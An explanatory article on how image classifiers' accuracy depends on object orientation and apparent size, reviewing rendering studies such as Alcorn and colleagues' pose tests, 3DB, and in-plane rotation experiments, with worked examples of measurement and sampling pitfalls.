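# Sensitivity of image classifiers to object pose, orientation and zoom

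## Pose, apparent size and how sensitivity to them is measured

An image classifier is a computer program that names the object in a picture. Its sensitivity to pose is how much its answer depends on the object's position relative to the camera, including which way the object faces, whether it has tipped over and how near it is. A classifier may label a school bus correctly from the front but mislabel the same bus when it is upside down or fills the frame. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) collected many such failures and related them to self-driving cars, which must handle oncoming objects at any angle.

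The classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers on example pictures. The examples usually come from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "school bus", "tennis ball" and "coffee mug". Given a new picture, the network computes a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which that answer is correct. Inception-v3, the Google network that Alcorn and colleagues mainly tested, has an accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-18, a smaller network with 18 layers, reaches 69.8%.

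Those percentages are averages over photographs that people chose to take. People usually photograph a bus upright, from the front or the side, and from far enough away that most of it fits in the frame. Such a familiar view is the object's canonical pose. An out-of-distribution pose is one that is absent from the training photographs or very rare in them. Because the test photographs follow the same habits as the training photographs, a classifier with high ImageNet accuracy could have almost any accuracy on overturned buses. Measuring that accuracy requires images in which someone has controlled the pose.

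### Pose and apparent size

Six numbers describe the pose of a rigid object relative to the camera. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, nearer or farther), and three give its orientation (yaw, pitch and roll). Yaw turns the object about the vertical axis, pitch tips it forward or back, and roll tips it sideways. Epic Games' *orientation*, a definition written for users of game-making software, uses the example of an aeroplane, which yaws when it turns left or right, pitches when its nose rises or dips, and rolls when one wing rises and the other drops.

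Graphics software applies these turns one after another, and the order affects the result. Alcorn and colleagues roll the object first, then pitch it, then yaw it, and finally shift it into place. A point v on the object's surface ends up at

v′ = T + R(yaw) · R(pitch) · R(roll) · v

where each R is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix and T is the shift. Pitch sits in the middle of the three turns, a detail that matters later, when a tester draws poses at random.

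An in-plane rotation turns an object about the camera's line of sight. The same surfaces stay in view, so the result looks like a rotated photograph. Any other rotation is a rotation in depth, which hides some surfaces and brings others into view. Which of the three angles gives an in-plane rotation depends on where the camera is. When a bus is seen head-on, roll is an in-plane rotation and pitch exposes the roof or the underside. From the side, pitch is the in-plane rotation. The distinction matters because anyone can test in-plane rotation by turning an ordinary photograph, whereas testing rotation in depth requires a new photograph or a 3D model.

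Apparent size is how large the object appears in the image. Three things set it: the object's real size, its distance from the camera, and the camera's zoom, which depends on the focal length of the lens. For an object of real height S at distance d, a lens of focal length f forms an image of height roughly

h ≈ f · S / d

A drill 20 cm tall, one metre from a 50 mm lens, makes an image about 10 mm high on the sensor. At two metres, the image is half as high and half as wide, so it covers about a quarter of the area. In general, the area varies roughly as 1/d², where d is the distance from the lens. The formula is approximate because the nearer parts of a solid object appear larger than the farther parts, and the error grows at close range.

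A classifier receives a grid of pixels, so a useful measure of apparent size is the share of the frame that the object fills. In the set-up of Alcorn and colleagues, half the camera's angle of view is 8.213°, so at distance d the frame covers a height of 2d · tan(8.213°), or about 0.29d. An object one unit tall therefore fills about 87% of the frame's height from four units away and 43% from eight.

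A longer lens and a shorter camera distance both enlarge the object, but they produce different pictures. The manual of Blender, a 3D graphics program, describes focal length as the control for how much of the scene is visible at once. Increasing it magnifies the view without changing the perspective. Moving the camera closer also exaggerates the near parts of the object and hides some surfaces at its edges. A "zoom" test that moves the camera therefore also changes the viewpoint slightly.

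### A rendering test, step by step

Most of the detailed measurements use renders, images that graphics software computes from a 3D model, because changing the pitch by exactly 10° while holding the light, background and distance still is trivial with a 3D model but hard with a real object such as a drill. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a general tool for such tests, built at MIT and Microsoft Research with Blender as its default renderer. The peer-reviewed version (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) keeps the same workflow.

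The tester first chooses objects and surroundings. Each object is a 3D model, a mesh of small triangles wrapped in an image of the object's surface, and it must depict something the classifier has a label for. Leclerc and colleagues assembled models for 16 ImageNet classes, among them a tennis ball, a lemon, a hammer, a coffee mug and a drill. Some models came from a public set of household objects, and the team bought the other objects and scanned them in 3D. They also downloaded 408 panoramic images, which supply both the backdrop and the lighting, and used 20 of them in the tests that covered every object. Alcorn and colleagues placed their 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, against a plain backdrop in the average colour of ImageNet. A classifier can sometimes guess a label from the background alone, and a plain backdrop removes that help. Varied backgrounds are closer to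 ordinary use, but they add a second source of error to the result.

Before changing an object's pose, the tester needs to know that the classifier recognises the 3D model in an easy pose. Alcorn and colleagues started from about 100 purchased models and kept the 30 best. They rendered each at twelve yaw angles and three distances, all views common in ImageNet, and Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of those renders correctly, slightly better than its score on photographs. In the corresponding check by Leclerc and colleagues, ResNet-18 correctly labelled every easy render of the baseball and the lemon and 63.3% of those of the drill, but only 17.5% of those of the bowl and 13.4% of those of the mug. The same network scores 84% on ImageNet photographs of bowls and 42% on those of mugs. Leclerc and colleagues call their render rates "reasonable", but the rates for the bowl and the mug are low. An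 object that starts at 13% has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop after rotation is weak evidence that rotation did no harm.

In 3DB, a "control" is a part of the scene that can be varied. The software includes more than ten controls, covering orientation, position, camera, lighting, surface texture and background. The orientation control takes three angles, each of which runs through the full circle by default. The camera control has a zoom factor with a default range of 0.5 to 2. According to the documentation, the whole object is visible with a small margin at a factor of 1, and the camera is closer above 1 and farther away below 1. The software first sets the focal length, then moves the camera until the object has the requested size. The factor is relative to the object's own extent, so a golf ball and a drill both nearly fill the frame at a factor of 1, despite their different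 real sizes.

The tester must then choose which combinations to render, since there are too many to render them all. 3DB's *Writing a configuration file* offers two ready-made search policies. Grid search takes a fixed number of values for each parameter and tries every combination, so the number of renders multiplies with each added parameter. Ten values for each of the six pose numbers already make a million renders per object. Random search draws each combination afresh and stops after a set number. It samples from the whole space however small that number is, but two renders hardly ever share the same orientation, so the analyst has to sort the results into bins afterwards. Studies differ enormously in how many images they can render. Leclerc and colleagues report that an image with a complex background takes 15 seconds to render, and at that pace one machine would need almost six months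 for a million images. They ran many machines in parallel and reached about 100 images a second. Alcorn and colleagues used a faster and simpler renderer and made three million random renders of each object, a million under each of three lighting levels.

The software then renders a scene, shrinks the image to the classifier's input size, runs the classifier and compares its top prediction with the correct label. It can log the image, the prediction, the identity of the object and the value of every control. The 3DB tutorial experiment is a small run that uses ResNet-18, 256×256-pixel images, random orientations, zoom factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and 20 random draws for each pairing of object and background. A few lines of code then compute the accuracy for each background from the log.

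Grouping a log by object and orientation gives a per-object analysis, which shows the accuracy for each 3D model and how much it varies. Grouping by orientation alone gives an aggregate analysis, which pools all the objects to show tendencies they share. 3DB's dashboard has a panel for each analysis and another for individual failures. It can also draw a pose heatmap, a grid coloured by accuracy, with any two parameters as its axes.

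### Measures of sensitivity

All the measures start from one quantity. Let A(o, θ, z) be the accuracy for object o at orientation θ and zoom z:

A(o, θ, z) = correct renders of o at θ and z ÷ all renders of o at θ and z

The renders in such a group still differ in whatever else the tester varied, such as the background or the object's position in the frame, and A averages over those differences. With random search, θ and z stand for narrow bins of values.

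Averaging A over zoom isolates orientation and gives A(o, θ), one number per object and orientation. Averaging over orientation gives A(o, z) in the same way. Either average can hide an interaction between orientation and zoom. If a classifier recognises an upright kettle at every zoom but an overturned kettle only close up, neither average shows that it fails only on overturned kettles seen from farther away.

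To measure how much orientation matters, analysts look at the spread of A(o, θ) across orientations, because the mean only describes how hard the object is overall. The range is the highest value minus the lowest. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, so a single unusual orientation barely changes it. Leclerc and colleagues show both in box plots, with one box per object. A line marks the median, the box spans the middle half of the values, and dots mark orientations that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the box. A tall box means that accuracy depends heavily on orientation.

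Small samples inflate the measured range. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.5 at each of four headings, so heading has no effect, and the tester renders 20 images per heading. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.11, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 0.23. This gap grows as more orientations are compared. A reported range is therefore hard to interpret without the number of renders used for each orientation.

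Other measures start from poses that the classifier labels correctly and test how often changing them causes errors. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 such poses of each object and, 100 times per pose, replaced one of the six pose numbers with a random value while keeping the other five fixed. The failure rate is the share of those renders that the classifier mislabels. For yaw, the median across their objects was 69%. The new yaw could be any angle, so this figure covers large turns as well as small ones. Replacing all six numbers at once would give a failure rate of about 97%, because Inception-v3 was right on only about 3% of wholly random poses in the same study. A failure rate of 69% is bad, but it means that the classifier was right about ten times as often after a random change of yaw from a correct pose as it was on a random pose, which implies that correct poses cluster.

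Alcorn and colleagues used the same renders to estimate the smallest change that causes an error. For each starting pose, they found the closest new value that led to a wrong label, then took medians over poses and over objects. The median for yaw was 10.31°. They describe this as a change "as small as" 10.31°, which understates the finding, because half the objects had a smaller value. The procedure also tends to overestimate the smallest change. With 100 random values spread around a circle, the nearest is on average about 2° from the starting angle, and the procedure misses any failure closer in or between two tested values.

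Sensitivity to pose can be measured in the average case or the worst case. Average-case sensitivity describes how often the classifier is wrong, and how much that varies, over poses drawn from a stated distribution. Worst-case sensitivity concerns the most damaging pose a tester can find. Leclerc and colleagues place their work mainly on the average-case side, while Alcorn and colleagues measured both. In their worst-case test, Alcorn and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance and searched for a pose that would make Inception-v3 produce it. One method moved each pose parameter slightly up and down, re-rendered the object to find which direction raised the wrong label's probability, and took 100 small steps that way. Its median success rate over pairs of object and label was 92%, against 78% for random search. The labels were ones that random search had already found often. More searching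 can only lower the worst accuracy found, so worst-case figures are comparable only when testers search equally hard.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the accuracy for a ball and a drill at four headings (yaw values), averaged over zoom and background.

| Heading | Ball | Drill | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 90° | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
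| 180° | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 270° | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Range | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The ball's mean is (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.90 + 0.89) ÷ 4 = 0.8925, and its range is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The drill's mean is 1.80 ÷ 4 = 0.45, and its range is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. At 0° the two objects are almost equally easy, so a tester who used only that heading would find no problem.

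The pooled mean of 0.67 is 0.22 too low for the ball and 0.22 too high for the drill. The drill accounts for nearly all of the dependence on heading, but the pooled range of 0.375 makes that dependence look moderate and shared by both objects. At 180° the classifier is right on nine in ten renders of the ball and one in ten renders of the drill, so the pooled figure of 0.50 wrongly suggests that it is right about half the time on each.

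Reporting each object's mean separately only partly solves this problem. A third object with an accuracy of 0.45 at every heading would have the same mean as the drill and a range of zero. The classifier would do equally poorly on that object from every side, whereas it does well on the drill from one side and almost always fails from the opposite one, so the two objects need different remedies. Leclerc and colleagues found the same contrast between the ball and the drill in their own models, with more extensive data.

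### How the choice of poses changes the result

The drill's mean of 0.45 gives each heading a quarter of the weight, though nothing about the drill or the classifier requires this. Any claim that a classifier recognises a certain share of poses also depends on a choice of weights, and with three rotation angles it is easy to make that choice without noticing.

Alcorn and colleagues drew random orientations by sampling yaw, pitch and roll independently, each evenly over the full circle. The tutorial *Random Sampling on SO(3)* (2020) describes drawing the three angles evenly as a "common but wrong method" of getting uniform rotations. SO(3) is the mathematical name for the set of all rotations in space.

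To see why, imagine an arrow from the centre of the object out through its nose. Yaw and pitch decide where the arrow points, and roll spins the object about the arrow. If every orientation is to count equally, the tip of the arrow must be as likely to land on one patch of a surrounding sphere as on any other patch of the same area. On that sphere yaw plays the part of longitude and pitch the part of latitude. A thin band at latitude p, of width dp, has a circumference of 2π · cos(p) and therefore an area of 2π · cos(p) · dp. Bands near the equator are long. Bands near the poles are short and deserve few samples. Roll has no preferred value, so it adds no further factor, and the even measure over orientations is

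dμ = (1 / 8π²) · cos(pitch) · d(yaw) · d(pitch) · d(roll)

with pitch running from −90° to 90° and the other two angles through the full circle. If pitch also runs through the full circle, every orientation occurs twice. The factor becomes |cos(pitch)| and the constant halves. orix, a software library for working with orientations, has a sampling method with the same cosine factor. The factor belongs to whichever angle comes in the middle of the three turns, which in the order given earlier is pitch.

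LaValle (2020), in *Using the Correct Measure*, formally defines "even" sampling of orientations using the Haar measure, under which the measure of any set of orientations stays the same when the whole set is turned by a fixed rotation. Drawing the three angles evenly does not meet this definition and introduces what LaValle calls an "unintentional bias". Samples crowd together near the poles because a band there gets as many samples as an equally wide but longer band at the equator. Bourke (2020), in *Uniform vector on sphere given rotation angles*, describes the same crowding at the two poles for a point turned about two axes by uniform angles. At the pole, where the object's nose points straight up, yaw and roll turn it about the same line, so infinitely many combinations of the two give the same orientation.

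Drawing pitch evenly over-represents orientations in which the object's nose points within 30° of straight up or straight down. These orientations make up a third of the sample (60° out of 180°), compared with 13.4% (1 − sin(60°)) when the tester samples uniformly over all rotations.

| Direction of the object's nose | Even over orientations | Even draws of the three angles |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30° of level | 50.0% | 33.3% |
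| 30° to 60° from level | 36.6% | 33.3% |
| Within 30° of straight up or down | 13.4% | 33.3% |

Drawing the angles evenly samples steep poses, those more than 60° from level, about two and a half times as often as sampling orientations evenly. These poses are also unfamiliar for most vehicles and tools, so the bias tends to make a classifier look worse than it is. For example, a hypothetical classifier that recognises 20% of poses less than 60° from level and 2% of steeper ones would score 17.6% overall if orientations were sampled evenly, but 14.0% if the angles were drawn evenly.

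The best-known figure in the field comes from Alcorn and colleagues, who found that Inception-v3 correctly labelled a median of 3.09% of random poses across 30 objects. Correcting for the uneven sampling of orientations means weighting each render by |cos(pitch)| and dividing by the average weight, 2/π. This increases a render's weight by at most a factor of π/2, about 1.57, so the corrected median cannot exceed 4.9%. The finding that the classifier fails on the great majority of orientations therefore still holds. Comparisons between objects are less secure, because the correction could raise one object's share by close to the maximum factor while barely changing, or even lowering, another's.

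A tester can easily avoid the problem by drawing yaw and roll evenly and computing pitch as arcsin(2u − 1), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. LaValle recommends drawing a random unit quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes a rotation and has no poles where samples can crowd. A tester who already has a log of unevenly drawn renders can apply the cosine weights afterwards. A grid search with equal steps in pitch has the same crowding as a random search, and the orientation control in 3DB makes it likely because its default ranges cover the full circle for all three angles.

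Distance raises a similar difficulty, and here no natural measure settles it. If a tester draws distances evenly between 4 and 28 units, half the renders lie beyond 16 units, where the object covers less than a sixteenth of the area it covers at 4. A tester who draws zoom factors between 0.7 and 1.3 keeps the object large in every render. The two could test the same classifier on the same 3D model, sample orientations in the same way, and still report very different shares of recognised poses.

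Weighting all orientations equally is not always appropriate either. It measures what portion of all possible orientations the classifier can handle, so a bus standing on its nose counts as much as a bus on its wheels. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call the task of classifying an object in an arbitrary pose ill-posed. To estimate how often a classifier will fail in a workshop or on a road, one needs to know how often each pose occurs there. If workers in the invented example hold the drill at 0° in 70% of cases and at each of the other headings in 10%, the classifier's mean accuracy is 0.69 instead of the 0.45 obtained with equal weights, although its accuracy at 180° is still 0.10.

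## How accuracy changes as an object is turned

Inception-v3 classifies vehicles accurately as they turn on level ground. In a preliminary check by Alcorn and colleagues, every object stood upright, and the network classified it correctly in 83% of views. The correct label was among its five most likely answers in 97% of views. When all six pose parameters varied at random, accuracy for the median object was 3.09%. Orientation accounts for much of that difference, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

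| | Upright views | Random poses |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Upright, twelve headings | Any yaw, pitch and roll |
| Distance | 4, 6 or 8 units | Anywhere in a 28-unit range |
| Position | Centred | Anywhere with the object's centre in the frame |
| Background | White | Grey |
| Accuracy, mean over objects | 83.23% | 7.09% |
| Accuracy, median object | not given | 3.09% |

The last two rows matter because the usual comparison is between a mean of 83.23% and a median of 3.09%. The median comes from 30 scores, which range from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. Alcorn and colleagues write that classifiers correctly label only 3.09% of the pose space. That fairly describes a typical object, but the mean over their objects is 7.09%, more than twice as high.

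### How much of the fall comes from orientation

Distance lowered the random-pose score. Alcorn and colleagues do not give the camera's position in the main experiment, but in a second renderer, which they set up to match the first closely, the object was between 2 and 30 units away. If the main experiment used the same distances, 79% of its renders showed the object from more than 8 units away, farther than in any of the upright views. An object one unit tall fills only about 12% of the frame's height at 30 units. The correct answers came disproportionately from the near end of the range, which is an effect of apparent size.

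A rough calculation limits how much distance can explain. The upright views came from distances of 4 to 8 units, and a four-unit stretch is a seventh of the random renders' 28-unit range, wherever the camera stood. If every correct random render fell inside that stretch, the median accuracy there would be 7 × 3.09%, or about 22%. Correcting for the oversampling of steep poses could multiply this by at most 1.57, which gives 34%. Under the same assumptions, applied to each object separately and capped at 100%, the mean would be no more than 47%. Both upper limits are far below 83%, and the real values are probably much lower.

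The remaining gap still reflects both orientation and position, because only the object's centre had to be inside the frame and a nearby bus could lose half its body at the edge. Alcorn and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by centring 15 four-wheeled vehicles in the frame at one fixed depth near the camera. They set yaw to 45° and varied only pitch and roll. Inception-v3 mislabelled all 15 vehicles at 83% of the sampled poses. Correcting for steep poses could lower that share, but not below 73%. Neither distance nor cropping at the edge can explain the result, because both stayed the same while the vehicles turned.

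Lighting had a smaller but not negligible effect. Alcorn and colleagues measured each object's accuracy under bright, medium and dark lighting and recorded the largest difference between any two levels. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points. They conclude that lighting would not change their main finding, and they are right, because accuracy was low at every level. But 2.29 points is large compared with the median accuracy of 3.09%, so a small difference between two objects' scores may reflect the lighting more than their shapes.

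The wrong answers varied widely. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 produced 990 of its 1,000 possible labels. Even among errors with a probability of at least 0.7, the median object received 240 different wrong labels. The network usually assigned lower probabilities to wrong answers (typically 0.21) than to correct ones (typically 0.41). Ignoring low-probability answers would therefore remove many errors, but also many correct answers.

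### Changing one rotation at a time

Tests that change only one pose parameter start from poses the network already labels correctly, so their results depend less on the choice of distances. If the network recognises a bus at 6 units and fails when only its roll changes, a change in distance did not cause the failure. The crowding of samples near the poles also matters less, because rotation about a single axis has no poles and the crowding affects only the choice of starting poses.

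| Angle replaced | Median failure rate | Median smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Each entry is a median of medians, first over an object's starting poses and then over the 30 objects. In an invented example with three objects, if the median failure rates were 40% for a bench, 70% for a bus and 85% for a cab, the reported figure would be 70%. It would still be 70% if the bench's rate were 5%, so the table doesn't show how much the objects differ. The three rows may also describe different objects, since the object with the median rate for yaw may not have the median rate for roll.

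The smallest changes are less precise than their values in degrees suggest. Alcorn and colleagues list them in radians, as 0.18, 0.14 and 0.16, and the degrees are converted from those rounded values. Rounding alone makes each figure uncertain by about 0.3° either way, and the random spacing of the tested angles adds more uncertainty. The differences between the three angles are therefore weak evidence that pitch is the most sensitive.

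Failure rates were lower for new yaw values than for new pitch or roll values. Yaw comes last in the order of turns, so changing it leaves the object's tilt unchanged, whereas changing pitch or roll tips the object. People photograph cars from all sides but seldom on their roofs, which probably explains the difference. Moving the object within the frame caused fewer failures than any of the rotations, with a median failure rate of 42% for horizontal shifts and 49% for vertical ones.

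The failure rate for yaw is 69%, despite 83% accuracy on upright headings, because the starting poses came from the random renders and many were not upright. If a pose counts as upright when the object is tipped by no more than 15° in both pitch and roll, drawing the angles uniformly produces an upright pose only 1.4% of the time. For an object that the network recognises in 3.09% of random poses, upright poses therefore make up fewer than half of the starting points, even if the network recognises every one of them.

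Most of the starting poses for a typical object were already tilted, and many were probably close to being misclassified. The typical probability for correct random renders was 0.41, well below the mean of 0.78 for the upright views, though these are different kinds of average. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of the risk that a car turning a corner becomes unrecognisable. A test starting with upright, centred objects would probably find a much lower rate for yaw. The difference might be smaller for pitch and roll, because a large change in either angle takes an upright object out of its familiar range of poses.

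Using ResNet-18 and realistic surroundings, Leclerc and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely with orientation for the drill, but much less for the tennis ball and the baseball. The balls are a useful control because they were shown with the same renderer and surroundings as the drill, so a general defect in the images should have affected them too. Apart from its seams, a ball looks almost the same after any rotation, while a drill can show its long side in one pose and little more than its tip in another.

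### Whether other networks fail on the same poses

An error matters less if only one network makes it, because a second network could catch it. To test whether networks share errors, Alcorn and colleagues picked, for each object, 1,350 renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. They gave these renders to two other networks trained on ImageNet, and the median error rates were 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

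AlexNet's 99.9% error rate on poses that had fooled Inception-v3 is poor evidence that the two networks fail on the same poses, because AlexNet misclassifies almost every random pose anyway. In a separate part of the study, its median error rate on random poses of the same objects was 99.67%, so selecting the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 raised its error rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The 99.9% does confirm that AlexNet handles unusual poses very badly.

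ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1% of its own. With 1,000 possible labels, independent errors would match much less often unless they were concentrated in a few classes. ResNet-50 in particular seems to confuse some of the same classes as Inception-v3.

Alcorn and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison with YOLOv3, a detector that locates objects in a picture as well as naming them. It had been trained on MS COCO, a different collection of photographs. They tested the 13 objects that YOLOv3 had labels for and detected reliably in upright views. YOLOv3 was right on 81.03% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but on 24.50% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. The gap of 57 points shows that poses hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, even though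 their training photographs and tasks differ. The agreement varied by object. Among the renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, YOLOv3 recognised 0.30% of the school buses and 67.19% of the umbrellas.

Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared errors. The training photographs may leave out unusual poses, or the networks may be fragile even near familiar ones. In support of the first, they searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of each object's class for the five most similar to some of the mislabelled renders, and found none in a similar pose. But they measured similarity with the internal features of AlexNet, which fails on nearly all such poses, so the search could have missed a photograph of an overturned bus, for example. The small turns that caused errors in the single-angle tests fit the second explanation, and both could be true.

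### In-plane rotation of ordinary photographs

Turning a photograph back undoes an in-plane rotation, except for anything the frame cut off. This doesn't work for rotation in depth, because the new view lacks the surfaces that are now hidden. Rotating a photograph also rotates the background, as tilting the camera would, whereas a renderer can turn the object while keeping the floor and horizon level.

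Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how small in-plane rotations affect ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They limited the angle to 30° in either direction so that the pictures still looked normal to a person. The network labelled 75.96% of the unrotated photographs correctly, and 67.90% after a random rotation in that range. They also tested every photograph at 31 angles, 2° apart, and accuracy fell to 44.98% when they counted a photograph as correct only if the network was right at all of them. About 41% of the photographs that ResNet-50 recognised unrotated were therefore misclassified at one or more of these angles.

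Shifting the photographs did less harm than rotating them. Random shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height reduced accuracy to 73.24%, and the worst of 25 shifts reduced it to 60.42%. Combining shifts and rotations did much more harm, and accuracy fell to 31.42% when Engstrom and colleagues searched all 775 combinations for the worst one. The worst of just ten random combinations for each photograph reduced it to 47.83%, so finding a failure takes few attempts and no knowledge of the network's internal workings.

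The network could misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and misclassify it again further on. If rendered objects behave the same way, the smallest change that causes an error, such as the 10.31° for yaw in the rendered tests, may be an isolated gap in a range of poses that the network mostly recognises, rather than the edge of that range.

Rotating a rectangular picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners and leaves empty triangles, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. To test whether the lost content caused the errors, they gave each photograph a black border wide enough to keep all of it in view, and trained a network on pictures with the same border. The network correctly classified 73.60% of unrotated pictures but only 23.81% at the worst angle. Accuracy fell further than without the border, so lost content cannot be the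 main cause.

The border may have introduced its own problem, since a network that had only seen upright black frames then had to deal with a tilted one. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they filled the gaps with mirrored picture content in training and with black in testing, or the reverse. Unfamiliar edges may therefore cause part of the effect attributed to rotation in such tests. Renders avoid this problem because the software turns the object inside a complete scene.

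Engstrom and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on rotated and shifted photographs. For one version, they applied a random change to each photograph every time it was used. For another, they used what they call worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random changes to each photograph and trains on the one on which the network performs worst.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Unrotated | Random angle within 30° | Worst of 31 angles |
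|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 69.28% | 47.25% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.74% | 61.06% |

Training with random rotations and shifts barely improved worst-angle accuracy and lowered accuracy on unrotated photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-angle accuracy by 16 points without lowering ordinary accuracy, but took about six times as long. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, random rotations and shifts helped much more, raising worst-angle accuracy from 24.71% to 76.33%. The benefit of training on rotated pictures depends on the data and on how the trainer chooses the rotations.

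The eight points that ResNet-50 lost to random in-plane rotation can't be compared directly with the 81% failure rate for roll in the rendered tests. The photographs started in ordinary poses and were turned by at most 30°, while the rendered objects started in mostly unusual poses and could turn all the way round. For many of the rendered views, roll was also partly a rotation in depth. The two results therefore don't show whether in-plane rotation or rotation in depth does more damage for the same angle, let alone that rotation in depth is ten times as harmful.

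### Newer image encoders

Alcorn and colleagues published their peer-reviewed paper in 2019, and the networks they tested were not new even then. Many later systems use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers describing its content. A separate step converts those numbers into a label. The encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from photographs without labels (self-supervised learning). CLIP, another encoder, is trained on pictures paired with text.

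Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, tested encoders of this kind on images rendered in Unreal Engine 5, a video game engine. The work is a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, so it carries less weight than a peer-reviewed study. The images show 3D objects from the public ShapeNet collection that match ImageNet classes. They vary in camera position, object material, lighting, background and the presence of fog. ResNet-50 did drastically worse on them than on photographs. DINOv2 and DINOv3 held up much better but, like the other networks, had poor accuracy when the camera pointed straight down at the object.

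The newer encoders' better overall results alone do not show that these networks are less sensitive to pose, because a network could gain the same advantage by coping better with fog or with a wooden aeroplane. The comparison between camera positions is more relevant, and it resembles the older result for single rotations. The front, left, right and back views differ only in yaw, while the overhead view adds a 90° change in pitch. The objects in the overhead renders were still upright, as they routinely are when seen by a camera on a drone or above a workbench.

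Five camera positions are too few to show how accuracy changes with angle. The set has no measurements in the 90° between a level view and an overhead one, so accuracy might decline steadily or drop sharply in the last few degrees. It also has no view from below and no objects lying on their sides.

Measured accuracy also depends on how an encoder's output is turned into a label. Leinberger used three methods. The first takes the label from the network's own final layer, if it has one. The second finds the labelled pictures with the most similar encoder output and takes a vote among their labels. The third trains a simple classifier on the encoder's output while leaving the encoder unchanged. If the labelled pictures show few objects from above, the second and third methods may both fail on overhead views even when the encoder's output contains enough information to identify the object. An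 encoder's accuracy on overhead views therefore depends partly on which labelled pictures are used.

Leinberger reports that further training an encoder on labelled pictures often destroyed its stability under changes in the scene and made it rely more on the background. Two classifiers built on DINOv2 may therefore differ in their sensitivity to pose if one uses the original encoder and the other uses an encoder that was trained further.

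## How accuracy changes with apparent size

Changing an object's apparent size can cause errors about as often as turning it does. When Alcorn and colleagues moved objects to new distances from the camera, the median failure rate was 81%, the same as for new roll angles. Turning an object changes which of its surfaces the camera sees, whereas changing its apparent size keeps most of the same surfaces in view but changes how many pixels they cover and how much background surrounds them.

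### What "zoom" can mean

Zoom can mean moving the camera, changing the focal length of the lens, or cropping or resizing the finished picture. To make a drill two metres away appear twice as tall, a photographer can move the camera to one metre away, double the focal length, or crop the existing picture to the middle half of its width and height and enlarge the crop to the original size.

| Operation | Perspective on the drill | Camera pixels across the drill | Width of wall in view |
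|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moves from 2 m to 1 m | Changes | Twice as many | 83% of the original |
| Focal length doubles | Stays the same | Twice as many | 50% |
| Middle half cropped and enlarged | Stays the same | No change | 50% |

The first two rows differ in how much of the wall stays in view. Moving the camera forward halves the distance to the drill but only reduces the distance to the wall from six metres to five, so most of the wall stays in view. A longer lens magnifies the drill and the wall equally, so less of the wall stays in view.

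Cropping gives the same framing as a longer lens but adds no detail. The missing detail often makes no difference to a classifier, because many classifiers first resize every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. Cropping a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to its middle half leaves 2,000 pixels across, far more than the classifier uses. But the same crop of a picture 256 pixels wide leaves only 128, and enlarging it produces a blur.

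Resizing a whole picture without cropping it changes the number of pixels the drill covers, but not the share of the frame it fills. Many networks accept pictures of more than one size, and their accuracy also depends on how many pixels the object covers.

Both main rendering studies changed the object's apparent size by changing its distance from the camera. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain backdrop, so only the object's size and perspective changed. In 3DB, the camera moves and the background is a panorama. The panorama behaves as if it were infinitely far away, so moving the camera closer to the object doesn't enlarge the background, but the object hides more of it as it grows in the image.

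### Changing the distance of a rendered object

Alcorn and colleagues tested depth with the same procedure they used for rotation, drawing each new depth from the whole 28-unit range. The 81% failure rate depends heavily on the width of that range, and a narrower one would have lowered it. Inception-v3's correct answers came mostly from poses near the camera, so most of the new depths moved the object away, often very far. Some failures at close range may also have little to do with size. An off-centre object kept its sideways position in the scene, so it moved towards the edge of the frame as it came closer.

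The smallest change in depth that caused an error had a median of 0.77 units. Alcorn and colleagues convert this to a 5.4% change in the area of the object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it in the picture. Since area is roughly proportional to the inverse square of distance, this corresponds to a change in distance of about 2.7%, or less than 1.5 metres for a bus 50 metres away.

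This conversion probably makes the classifier look more sensitive than it is. A shift of 0.77 units is 2.7% of the distance only for an object about 28 units away, at the far end of the range. For an object 8 units away, the same shift is almost a tenth of the distance, and it shrinks the object's apparent area by 17% if the object moves away or enlarges it by 22% if the object moves closer. Most of the starting poses were nearer to the camera than 28 units, so the typical change in area was probably well above 5.4%. Even so, a person would hardly notice a 20% change in area, and it should not affect which label is correct.

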